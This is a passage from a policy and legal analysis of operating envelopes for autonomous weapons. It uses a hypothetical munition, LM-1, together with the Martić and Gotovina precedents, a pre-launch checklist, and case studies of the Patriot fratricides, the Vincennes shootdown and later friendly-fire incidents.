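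The F-16 fighter has a similar system, in which the pilot is the "complex controller". Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When further delay would make a collision unavoidable, the system performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began using it in 2014. By 2019 it had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft, according to Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16. The system's designers made it intervene very late because pilots would not accept one that kept interrupting legitimate low flying.

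Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to machine learning in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Their example was an aircraft that steers along a runway using a neural network's reading of camera images. In their demonstration, several different monitors and a verified switch kept the system safe even when the network had defects.

LM-1 could use a simple controller to enforce its geographic box, time limit and link limit. The controller would keep calculating whether the munition could still turn away and reach the disposal area, and would take over before that became impossible. Engineers could verify the controller far more thoroughly than the recognition model, because it relies on position, time and speed. It would still be vulnerable to false satellite signals unless it had another way to check its position.

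The F-16's system also has a manoeuvre that is nearly always right, since climbing away from the ground rarely hurts anyone. LM-1 has a similar manoeuvre only while it has enough height, time and empty ground, and the ship's gun may have none. A simple controller also cannot recognise that a model has misclassified a tractor as a tank with high confidence. If the tractor is inside the box and no monitor raises an alarm, the controller will let the strike proceed.

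## The commander's duty to stay within the approved conditions

Monitors and fallbacks work only after launch, and they sometimes fail. Commanders can avoid many of these failures by not launching a weapon in conditions that its approval excludes. No treaty mentions operating envelopes, so a commander does not break international law merely by using a weapon outside its envelope. But doing so knowingly will often break existing treaty rules.

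### How a limit in an approval becomes a legal duty

The duties in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to verify targets and to choose the less harmful weapon depend on knowing how a weapon performs. A commander who activates LM-1, the example munition, verifies its targets partly by relying on its model to tell tanks from tractors. This is reasonable in conditions where testers have measured the model's error rate, but nobody has measured it in snow, which LM-1's envelope excludes. A commander who knows this and still launches over snow lacks the main basis for judging what LM-1 will strike and comparing it with other weapons. The launch is especially hard to defend if the commander could have waited for a thaw or used a weapon that works in snow.

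The legal importance of a limit depends on why the reviewers set it. Some limits restate the law, as in Buchan's example of an incendiary weapon that forces may not use against people. Breaking that limit is unlawful whatever the approval says. Other limits mark where the tests stopped, and some may only protect the equipment. An approval should give the reason for each limit, so a commander under pressure knows which ones protect civilians.

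Regular use outside the approved conditions also creates a problem for states bound by Article 36. If an army routinely sends LM-1 over snow, snow becomes one of the weapon's expected conditions of use, and nobody has reviewed the weapon for it.

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires combatant commanders (the senior officers in charge of American operations in each part of the world) to use these weapons in ways "consistent with their design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine", tactics and approval. If a weapon was exempt from the senior review, commanders also need specific approval before using it in a way that the exemption does not cover.

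"Consistent with" is looser than "within". A commander could argue that launching in slightly thicker smoke than the testers tried is consistent with tests in which performance fell only slowly as the smoke thickened. The clause is also policy, which the Pentagon can revise, and disobeying it is not in itself a war crime. But a court could still treat it as evidence of what a reasonable American commander would have done.

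### Lawful attacks outside the envelope

An attack outside the envelope may still comply with the law of armed conflict. Suppose enemy tanks are on a snow-covered plateau, and drones have watched all day without seeing a civilian, a medical vehicle or a friendly unit within 10 kilometres. LM-1's error rate in snow is unknown, but nothing on the plateau would be unlawful to strike. Launching would breach the approval but probably not Article 57.

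Evidence can also come from outside formal tests. If an army has logged a hundred flights over thin snow and checked what LM-1 selected, its commanders know something about how the munition performs there. A commander who leaves the approved conditions should therefore have to explain what evidence they relied on in place of the missing tests. This rule is sensible for an army's own inquiry, but in a criminal trial the prosecutor would still have to prove guilt.

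It is harder to answer the objection that the alternative may be worse. Suppose an enemy gun is shelling a town, and smoke hides 45% of its outline, more than LM-1's limit of 40%. The other option is unguided artillery, which staff expect to kill an average of 0.5 civilians. If LM-1 would kill two civilians on average when it struck the wrong object, and none when it hit the gun, then

break-even chance of a mistaken strike = 0.5 ÷ 2 = 25%.

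LM-1 is the safer choice if its chance of a mistake is below 25%. The duty to minimise civilian harm would therefore favour using LM-1 outside its approved conditions if trials just beyond the limit had shown a 3% chance of a mistake, but would favour the artillery if they had shown 30%. Without such trials, the commander can only guess which option is safer.

An army can plan for such cases by including an exception procedure in the approval. The procedure could name a senior officer who may authorise a launch outside the approved conditions after consulting a legal adviser and comparing the alternatives in writing. The alternatives should include having an operator choose the target, and not attacking.

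### Martić and the rockets fired at Zagreb

International judges have already condemned the use of a weapon partly because of the conditions in which soldiers fired it. In May 1995 Milan Martić, the president of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb on two successive days. The attacks killed seven people and injured 214. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted him of attacks on civilians, among other crimes.

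The weapon was the M-87 Orkan, an unguided rocket that scatters 288 bomblets over about two hectares. According to the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2007), its maximum range was 50 kilometres, and the crews fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away. At that distance a rocket could land about a kilometre off target in any direction, within an area of roughly 315 hectares. The defence ministry, one of the supposed targets, occupied about 12 hectares. If the rockets had fallen evenly over that area, only about one in 26 would have landed on the ministry.

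The trial judges found that the Orkan, "by virtue of its characteristics and the firing range in this specific instance", could not hit specific targets. They therefore considered it irrelevant whether there were military targets in Zagreb. They also inferred from the weapon's indiscriminate character that Martić had deliberately made civilians the object of the attack.

The appeal judges upheld the finding that the Orkan was indiscriminate, but in narrower terms than the trial judges, who had elsewhere called it an indiscriminate weapon without qualification. The ICTY's *Summary of the Appeal Judgement Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2008) describes the rocket as indiscriminate "as used in the circumstances of the case". On that reading, an army might lawfully fire the same rocket from closer range at tanks in open country, whereas the trial judges' wording might suggest that nobody could ever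 use it lawfully.

Martić's lawyers cited a much smaller typical error, an ellipse of 180 by 165 metres. The ICTY (2008) replied that nobody had shown how that figure was calculated, and that dispersion depends on range, among other things. The judges added that even an error of that size would not have made the trial court's finding unreasonable. A maker who quotes an overall accuracy for a weapon that uses machine learning, without stating the test conditions, could expect a similar reply.

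The precedent only partly supports operating envelopes. The Orkan's firing tables showed that it was highly inaccurate at that range, whereas LM-1's performance in snow is unknown and might be good. A court would have to go further than the ICTY did to condemn an attack on the ground that nobody knew how the weapon would perform. It would be easier to condemn an attack in conditions that reviewers had excluded because testers had recorded a high error rate in them.

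### Gotovina and the 200-metre standard

In a later case, the tribunal rejected an accuracy threshold on appeal because the evidence did not support it. The Croatian general Ante Gotovina commanded forces that shelled four towns in August 1995. Voudouri's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač* shows how much of the case depended on a 200-metre threshold. The trial judges presumed that any shell landing within that distance of a legitimate target was aimed at it, and treated shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. They sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

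In 2012 the appeal judges found that no evidence supported the trial judges' 200-metre margin of error. One expert had estimated the error of 155-millimetre guns at a range of 14.5 kilometres, but the Croatian guns were at least 18 kilometres from the towns. Another witness put the error of one type of gun at 70 to 75 metres, and a third suggested 400 metres. The trial judges had rejected 400 metres partly because it did not account for factors such as wind and air temperature, but their own figure did not either.

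Some shells had landed so far from any known target that inaccuracy seemed unlikely to explain them. The majority still had a reasonable doubt, because the gunners might have been firing at military vehicles moving through Knin, one of the four towns. The judges acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two. Judge Carmel Agius, one of the dissenters, asked how the same artillery could be accurate enough to hit a moving police car yet miss fixed military targets by hundreds of metres.

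In Martić's case, the experts had calculated the error for that rocket at that range. For a learned weapon, the equivalent would be error rates that testers had measured for each condition before the attack. The doubt about moving vehicles would be a greater problem, because a loitering munition is designed to search for targets that nobody has located in advance. After a strike on a tractor, an army could always suggest that a tank had been nearby, and investigators could settle the matter only with saved images and logs.

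### What a commander must know

The law of armed conflict does not explicitly require commanders to have technical knowledge of their weapons. But *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concludes that users must be able to foresee a weapon's likely effects well enough to avoid indiscriminate attacks. It leaves open whether verifying a target requires the commander to know the particular object the weapon will strike, the type of object, or everything in the area that could trigger it.

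Knowing LM-1's type is not enough, because a commander may know that it attacks tracked armour and still not know that it sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks. In *Algorithmic Fog of War* (2021), the legal scholars Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers make the related argument that the law does not directly regulate opaque AI, but that using a system whose behaviour people cannot foresee or explain may prevent them from meeting their legal duties.

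One common test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time, although lawyers dispute the details. Such a commander would need to know the model's error rates in the day's conditions, which civilian objects it tends to confuse with targets, and which changes its monitor is likely to miss, all of which Buchan's checklist for commanders could include. They would not need to understand how the model calculates its scores. The American directive requires the armed services to make sure commanders understand a weapon's limitations, including those an enemy could exploit.

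According to Bo and colleagues, experts disagree about whether the commander must make all the legal judgements or whether people along the chain of command can share them. Under either view, the commander depends on other people in practice. If an intelligence officer leaves decoys out of a briefing, the commander may launch LM-1 outside its envelope without knowing it.

### When a mistaken strike is a war crime

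Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, although prosecutors may use it as evidence that a commander meant to attack civilians. For the crime of attacking civilians, Additional Protocol I requires that the attacker acted "wilfully" and killed or seriously injured someone. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, requires that the attacker acted "intentionally" but does not require a casualty.

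| Commander's state of mind | Example with LM-1 | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Sends it to destroy farmers' tractors | Covered | Covered |
| Virtual certainty | Knows that it will almost certainly strike tractors | Covered | Covered |
| Recklessness | Knows that it may well strike tractors, and accepts the risk | Covered, according to the ICRC and international tribunals | Disputed |
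| Negligence | Never reads the list of excluded conditions | Not covered | Not covered |
| Accident | Could not have foreseen the fault | Not covered | Not covered |

A launch outside the approved conditions could fit any row of the table, so investigators would have to find out what the commander knew. At the ICTY, a person who gave an order was guilty if they were aware of a substantial likelihood that carrying it out would involve a crime. Knowing only that the error rate was unknown may not meet that standard, but knowing about earlier mistakes could. The judges in Martić's case pointed out that news coverage had made the effects of the first day's rockets known beyond doubt before the second day's attack. Similarly, a commander who had seen LM-1 strike a tractor in snow would find it much harder to excuse another launch over snow.

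It is also unsettled whether a person can commit the crime by failing to act. If an operator sees LM-1 diving at a tractor and does not press the cancel button, some national laws might count this as committing the crime, but delegates drafting the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions.

Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, superiors answer for crimes by people under their control. The Rome Statute makes military commanders liable if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A colonel who learned that a subordinate was recklessly sending LM-1 over a crowded road, and let it continue, could be liable.

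Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If the munition LM-1 strikes a tractor because its operator was merely careless, there may be no crime for the colonel in command to answer for. The ICTY convicted Martić for ordering the attacks on Zagreb himself, so its judgment did not depend on command responsibility.

### State responsibility when nobody is guilty

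A state can be responsible for breaching an international obligation even when no individual has committed a crime. The breach must result from conduct that counts as the state's own, which includes its soldiers' conduct even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A government therefore cannot escape responsibility by showing that its approval excluded use in snow and that the commander ignored this limit.

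The general rules on state responsibility do not require fault, but the specific rule a state is accused of breaking may require it. Some lawyers read the ban on making civilians the object of attack as covering only deliberate attacks. On that reading, LM-1 would not breach the ban if it misidentified a tractor as a tank. The United States has said that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction is not in itself a violation. Switzerland maintains that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those caused by malfunction.

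The duty to take precautions avoids much of this dispute because it concerns what people did before the strike. A state whose commander skipped a feasible check has probably breached Article 57, even if nobody intended any harm. It would have to make full reparation and might have to give assurances against repeating the breach. This is probably the most realistic legal consequence of carelessly using a weapon outside its approved conditions, but someone has to bring a claim, and the state that used the weapon usually holds the evidence.

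### A check before launch

LM-1's certificate is useful to a commander only as a set of questions they can answer in the field, so the table presents it as a check. LM-1's approval sets the ten-minute limit on information about civilians, but the other time limits are examples.

| What the commander confirms | Source | Maximum age at activation | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, sensors and computer are the approved versions and pass their self-tests | The munition and a technician | Since it was last switched on | Version numbers and test results |
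| The box is no larger than 3 by 3 kilometres, and the disposal area lies inside it | Map and loaded coordinates | Rechecked at activation | Coordinates |
| There are enemy armoured vehicles in the box, but no friendly armour, medical vehicles or wrecks | Drones and neighbouring units | 10 minutes | Images and the units contacted |
| There are no civilians in the box or within 2.5 kilometres, and someone has closed or is watching the roads | Drones and patrols | 10 minutes; roads watched throughout | Footage, observers and gaps in coverage |
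| The ground cover is permitted | Recent drone images | 24 hours, or since the last snowfall or shelling | Image and category |
| Light, weather and smoke will stay within limits for 20 minutes | Calculation, forecast and drones | 30 minutes for weather; 5 for smoke | Readings and forecast |
| The enemy is using no more than one of the listed countermeasures | Intelligence officer | 24 hours | Reports and their sources |
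| Testers have tried this combination of conditions | The reviewer's table of error rates | Current edition | The entry used |
| The operator's link works | Test message | 1 minute | Delay and longest gap |

Any "unknown" counts as a "no". Staff should check versions and ground cover first and civilians, smoke and the link last, because the answers for those last three go out of date sooner. If staff look for civilians first and then spend 12 minutes on the other items, the observation will be too old by the time they finish.

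After completing the table, the commander still has to judge whether the attack is lawful. They should write down the military advantage they expect, the civilian harm they foresee and why they rejected other weapons. If they use the exception procedure, the record should also name the officer who approved the exception. Bo and colleagues suggest that digital logs could help investigators trace a violation to particular people, although AI's opacity may make it hard to work out what went wrong. The army should store a copy where the unit cannot alter it.

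### Tanks in a pasture

In the first mission, four enemy tanks are parked under camouflage nets in a large pasture. The day is dry, with visibility of 8 kilometres, no smoke and the sun 35 degrees above the horizon. A drone surveyed the box and its buffer six minutes ago and detected no civilians, and patrols have closed the only road. The nearest friendly armour is 9 kilometres away. The reviewer's table shows no errors in 299 trials under this combination of conditions. The link is working and the self-tests have passed.

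The mission is clearly within the approved conditions, so the commander has a sound basis for relying on LM-1. Destroying the tanks offers a clear military advantage, and there is no sign that civilians would be hurt. The commander launches. Eight minutes later, the drone shows one of the crews climbing out of their tank with a white flag. The mission is still within all of LM-1's limits, but the operator has to stop the attack on that tank because people who surrender are protected.

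### Guns near a refugee route

In the second mission, three enemy self-propelled guns are shelling a town from a ploughed field. The ground, weather and light are within limits. A road runs 1.5 kilometres from the edge of the box. A drone saw nobody on it 25 minutes ago, and nobody is watching it now. Since the drone looked, a local official has phoned to say families are leaving a village 6 kilometres away, many of them on tractors.

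The check fails because the last observation is 15 minutes too old and the road is open. At 20 kilometres per hour, a tractor could travel from the village to the box in 18 minutes, so some families may already be there. Even if LM-1 wrongly selected only 1% of tractors and its errors were independent, it would have about a one in three chance of selecting at least one tractor if it examined 40.

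People in the town are dying, so waiting is also harmful. Ordinary artillery would not solve the problem, because Article 57 requires the commander to find out about the refugees before using any weapon. The best immediate step is to send a drone back to the road, which might take eight minutes. If the road and the surrounding area are empty and the drone can keep watching, the commander can repeat the check and launch LM-1. If the tractors are there, an operator could pick out the guns on live video and attack them with a guided weapon, provided the expected harm to the families is not excessive.

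Suppose the commander launches LM-1 without waiting, and it strikes only the guns. An investigation is unlikely, but the commander has probably still breached Article 57, because the law judges precautions by what was known and feasible beforehand. If LM-1 instead kills a family on a tractor, the official's call shows that the commander knew refugees might be in the area, and a prosecutor could use it to argue that the launch was reckless.

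## The Patriot fratricides of 2003 and the USS Vincennes

LM-1's missions are invented, but armed forces have used highly automated weapons in conditions very different from those their designers planned for. The best-documented cases come from air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft (fratricide). In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Neither weapon had a written operating envelope. After an accident it is easy to draft a limit that would have prevented it, so the fairer test is whether a drafter could have known enough to include that limit beforehand.

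### A Tornado over Kuwait

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In 2003 Patriot crews were assigned to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. Late on 22 March 2003, a Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen marked it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically with a code, but received no reply.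 The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and the navigator.

Patriot's computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide, which made them so broad that a jet descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

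The missing reply had two causes. The Tornado's encrypted transponder mode, Mode 4, had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have sent a query in a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure could have disabled both modes.

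The crew also had too little information from other units. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had known more about the air traffic. The staff who planned the Tornado's route home had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

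An operating envelope could have barred crews from using the self-defence mode without criteria matched to the local enemy, current IFF codes and a direct link to headquarters. The army could have checked all three before the battery went into service, and it knew that the communications equipment had not arrived. The Tornado's fault was much harder to detect, and its crew had checked their switches and seen nothing wrong. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

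Once the symbol appeared, the crew had no clearly safe response. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if the missile had been real. Switching off the radar would have removed the signal that an anti-radiation missile follows, but it would also have left nearby troops without protection from ballistic missiles. It would have been better to act earlier, by withholding permission to fire at anti-radiation missiles until the link and codes were in place, although this would have put the crew at greater risk from real ones.

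The two governments emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. Ivor Caplin, a defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The ministry spoke of "unique circumstances" (FlightGlobal, 2004), but a Patriot crew had shot down another friendly aircraft within two weeks.

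### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that, in the second incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US F-16 fighter, and the pilot responded by attacking the Patriot's radar. The pilot believed it belonged to an enemy missile system. Nobody died.

The Patriot crew had not fired in this case, but the radar's tracking was enough to provoke an attack. Holding fire on a doubtful target is therefore not always safe, and an envelope for a weapon with an active radar may need to limit when the weapon can track an aircraft as well as when it can shoot. A crew could obey such a limit only if they knew where friendly aircraft were.

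In early April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The public findings do not explain why, so it is hard to say which limit would have prevented the shootdown. One possibility is to require a second radar to confirm a ballistic missile before a crew fires. But the batteries often lacked the links to compare data from different radars, and waiting for confirmation could let a real missile through.

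### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, examined all three incidents. Its full report is classified, but according to the public summary, the United States sent up to 40 Patriot fire units and four allies sent another 22. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

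The board found that Patriot's operating rules, displays and software seemed "a poor match to the conditions". The system worked largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust it. That automation and trust would make sense in a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to examine each track and nearly everything coming towards them is hostile, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly.

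The same rule can work well when enemy missiles are common relative to friendly flights and badly when they are rare. Suppose it flags every enemy missile but also wrongly flags one friendly flight in 10,000. If an enemy fired 500 missiles during 1,000 friendly flights, the rule would flag all 500 missiles and an average of 0.1 aircraft. With nine missiles and 41,000 flights, it would flag all nine missiles and an average of 4.1 aircraft, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false.

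Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the coalition's 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. Testers would need about 61,000 independent flights without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below that, which is about one and a half times as many as the coalition flew in the whole war. Many sorties probably never came near a battery, so the risk to those that did was higher.

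An envelope could have limited the automatic mode to periods of heavy missile attack or to airspace with few friendly aircraft. Air commanders planned the sorties, so they could have told the batteries when many friendly aircraft would be flying nearby. Anyone drafting the envelope would also have had good reason to distrust IFF. The board said that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.

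The board recommended giving operators more control, and SpaceNews took the report to mean that Patriot had too much autonomy. Autonomy was only part of the problem. The crew that shot down the Tornado made the final decision, but they had one minute, a misleading symbol and little other information. An operator in that position is likely to approve whatever the machine suggests, so the board also called for better identification, better information sharing between units, and protected corridors for returning aircraft.

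### Iran Air Flight 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers and missiles and can track many aircraft at once. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airport served military and civilian aircraft. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

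Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry. His report, in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending as it approached; several remembered 7,000 to 8,000 feet |
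| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III only, which civilian aircraft use | Also Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, about 3.4 miles from its centre | Suspiciously far from the centre line |
| Identity | Aegis could not identify types of aircraft | An F-14 preparing to attack |

The transponder error probably began with a signal from Bandar Abbas airport. An operator had set his IFF equipment to interrogate aircraft at the airport's distance from the ship, and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. The operator attributed the reply to the airliner, and the identification "F-14" spread through the control room.

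The altitude error is harder to explain. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. A crew member who was sure an F-14 was attacking might then see it as descending. Fogarty also thought the crew member could have misread his display or confused the range, which was falling, with the altitude, which was rising. One officer remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

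Cox (2018), a Navy historian, offers another explanation in *The Fog of War*. The ship first tracked the airliner as number 4474, but the computers later changed this to 4131 and gave 4474 to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain, William Rogers, asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The inquiry's timeline lends this some support, since someone on the Vincennes briefly called up 4474 when it belonged to a jet 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. But Fogarty concluded that no tracks had been mixed up in the data link between the ships.

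Fogarty found that Aegis had worked very well, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and Fogarty still judged that he had acted prudently on the information he received. Fogarty found no negligence by US naval personnel and held Iran partly responsible because it had let an airliner fly near a battle.

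His superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles away could still attack.

### An ocean system in a crowded gulf

According to Fogarty, the Navy's tools for telling friendly and hostile aircraft apart "were designed primarily for the open ocean environment". If a ship far from land picks up an aircraft on radar 200 nautical miles away, approaching at 380 knots, the crew have half an hour before the aircraft comes within 10 miles. The Vincennes first detected Flight 655 when it was 47 miles away, over the runway.

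Eighteen civil air routes also covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters, and more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area each week. Even so, local orders required American ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Like Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, this rule was broad enough to cover harmless aircraft. Crist ordered a correction after the shootdown.

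The crew's training had not prepared them well to tell an airliner from an enemy fighter. In an exercise in the Philippines, they had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft from normal air traffic, but they relied mainly on Mode 4, the encrypted code that friendly military aircraft send. Neither airliners nor enemy fighters send that code, so it cannot distinguish between them. The ship had also missed two of the usual exercises for the Gulf because the Navy deployed it early. Fogarty recommended that some target drones in future exercises fly like airliners and send civilian codes.

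A suitable operating envelope might have allowed missile fire near a civilian airport only after a second person or ship had confirmed the target's altitude and transponder code. Commanders could have foreseen the need for this rule. On 8 June, less than a month before the Vincennes fired, another American warship had challenged a British Airways flight. The flight turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner, and the US embassy sent a letter of apology.

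Excluding Aegis cruisers from the Gulf would have been simpler but dangerous. The Navy needed protection from Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which could arrive within seconds of launch, and Crowe considered an Aegis cruiser the best defence. Requiring crews to confirm an aircraft's altitude would have been a better compromise.

The crew could have met that requirement within seconds. The large screens that senior officers watched did not show altitude, but the console in front of Rogers' main adviser on air threats did. Crist noted that a glance at it would have shown the aircraft climbing. Rogers could also have asked USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away. According to Cox, its captain had judged the aircraft to be an airliner but did not report this because he assumed the Vincennes had better information.

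Radio warnings were a poor test of the aircraft's intentions. The Vincennes sent ten, all on distress frequencies rather than air traffic control frequencies. The warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy talking to controllers to monitor the civilian distress frequency. Yet the crew treated the silence as a sign of hostility, much as Patriot's software later did with the Tornado.

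Even if Rogers had confirmed the altitude, his decision would have been difficult. Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed civil routes and sent civilian codes, so a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code could still have been hostile. Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles, the range at which he had said he would engage, and his missiles became less effective inside 10 miles. But the correct data would have removed two of the strongest reasons for believing the aircraft was an attacking F-14.

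### How far the cases support operating limits

Neither Aegis nor Patriot used a learned model to identify these aircraft. After the Tornado was shot down, investigators could examine Patriot's written criteria and conclude that they were too broad. A learned model has no written criteria to examine. The cases therefore provide little evidence about how often weapons that use learned models will fail, but they show how automation and its users can fail when conditions change.

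The Patriot evidence is stronger than the Vincennes evidence. The Patriot system's classification rules and automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but failed when many friendly aircraft were flying. However, a working transponder would have saved the Tornado even with the same rules, and better training might have taught the crew to look for false alarms. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

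On the Vincennes, the sensors recorded the right altitude and transponder code, and people made the mistakes and decided to fire. The crew of the Sides watched the same aircraft over the same crowded gulf and reached the right conclusion, so conditions in the Gulf cannot fully explain the mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because the airliner was flying towards the Vincennes but only crossing in front of the Sides, and the Sides was not in the gun battle.

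Rogers' command of the ship is another competing explanation. The Vincennes had crossed into Iranian waters while pursuing the gunboats, and Cox reports that some other naval officers blamed Rogers' aggressive handling of the ship. Rogers had also rearranged the duties in his control room, which left an inexperienced officer in an important air-defence post and gave his main adviser on air threats the extra job of talking on the radio. An envelope limited to weather, geography and air traffic would not have covered these problems. The envelope for a supervised weapon should also state how many trained people must be on duty and how many other tasks they may have.

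Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving outside the air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts. The ship's tapes showed that it was climbing inside the corridor. Without them, investigators would have had to rely largely on the crew's honest but mistaken memories.

### USS Gettysburg and the losses of 2026

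Some later shootdowns look similar. On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both aviators in the downed jet survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-ship cruise missile like those the Houthi movement in Yemen had fired at the ships.

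As with the Patriot cases, the crew mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile. But these ships were under a real missile and drone attack, so the crew had more reason to expect one. The aircraft came from a carrier in the same group, so the information needed to recognise it was available nearby. A suitable limit would have required the cruiser to have reliable, current information on the carrier's aircraft before firing at anything that might be one of them. Without it, the crew would have had to check with the carrier first, which could have let a real missile get closer.

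According to Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training with the carrier group, poor cohesion within the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that crew members did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025) also cites failed equipment. Officials called the shootdown preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

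The evidence from 2026 is much thinner. On 2 March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarised later reporting suggesting that a Kuwaiti fighter responding to drones had fired the missiles, though CENTCOM had not publicly confirmed this. If so, the losses resulted from a pilot's mistake rather than a ground battery's classification rules.

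On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after its pilot ejected. Two days later the US military said that another American aircraft had downed it through "incorrect targeting" (Phillips, 2026, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*). *CENTCOM confirms American F-16 that crashed near Strait of Hormuz was downed* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reported that the incident happened amid Iranian drone and missile threats and was still under investigation. The 2026 losses again involved friendly aircraft flying amid drones and missiles, but investigators have not yet said publicly whether software, missing information or a pilot's judgement caused the misidentifications.

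## Renewing the approval when software, terrain or enemy changes

An approval can go out of date even if everyone obeys it, for example when engineers retrain the model, the army moves from farmland to desert, or the enemy starts using a new kind of camouflage net. The test results behind the approval may then be poor evidence of how the weapon will perform.

### What ends an American approval

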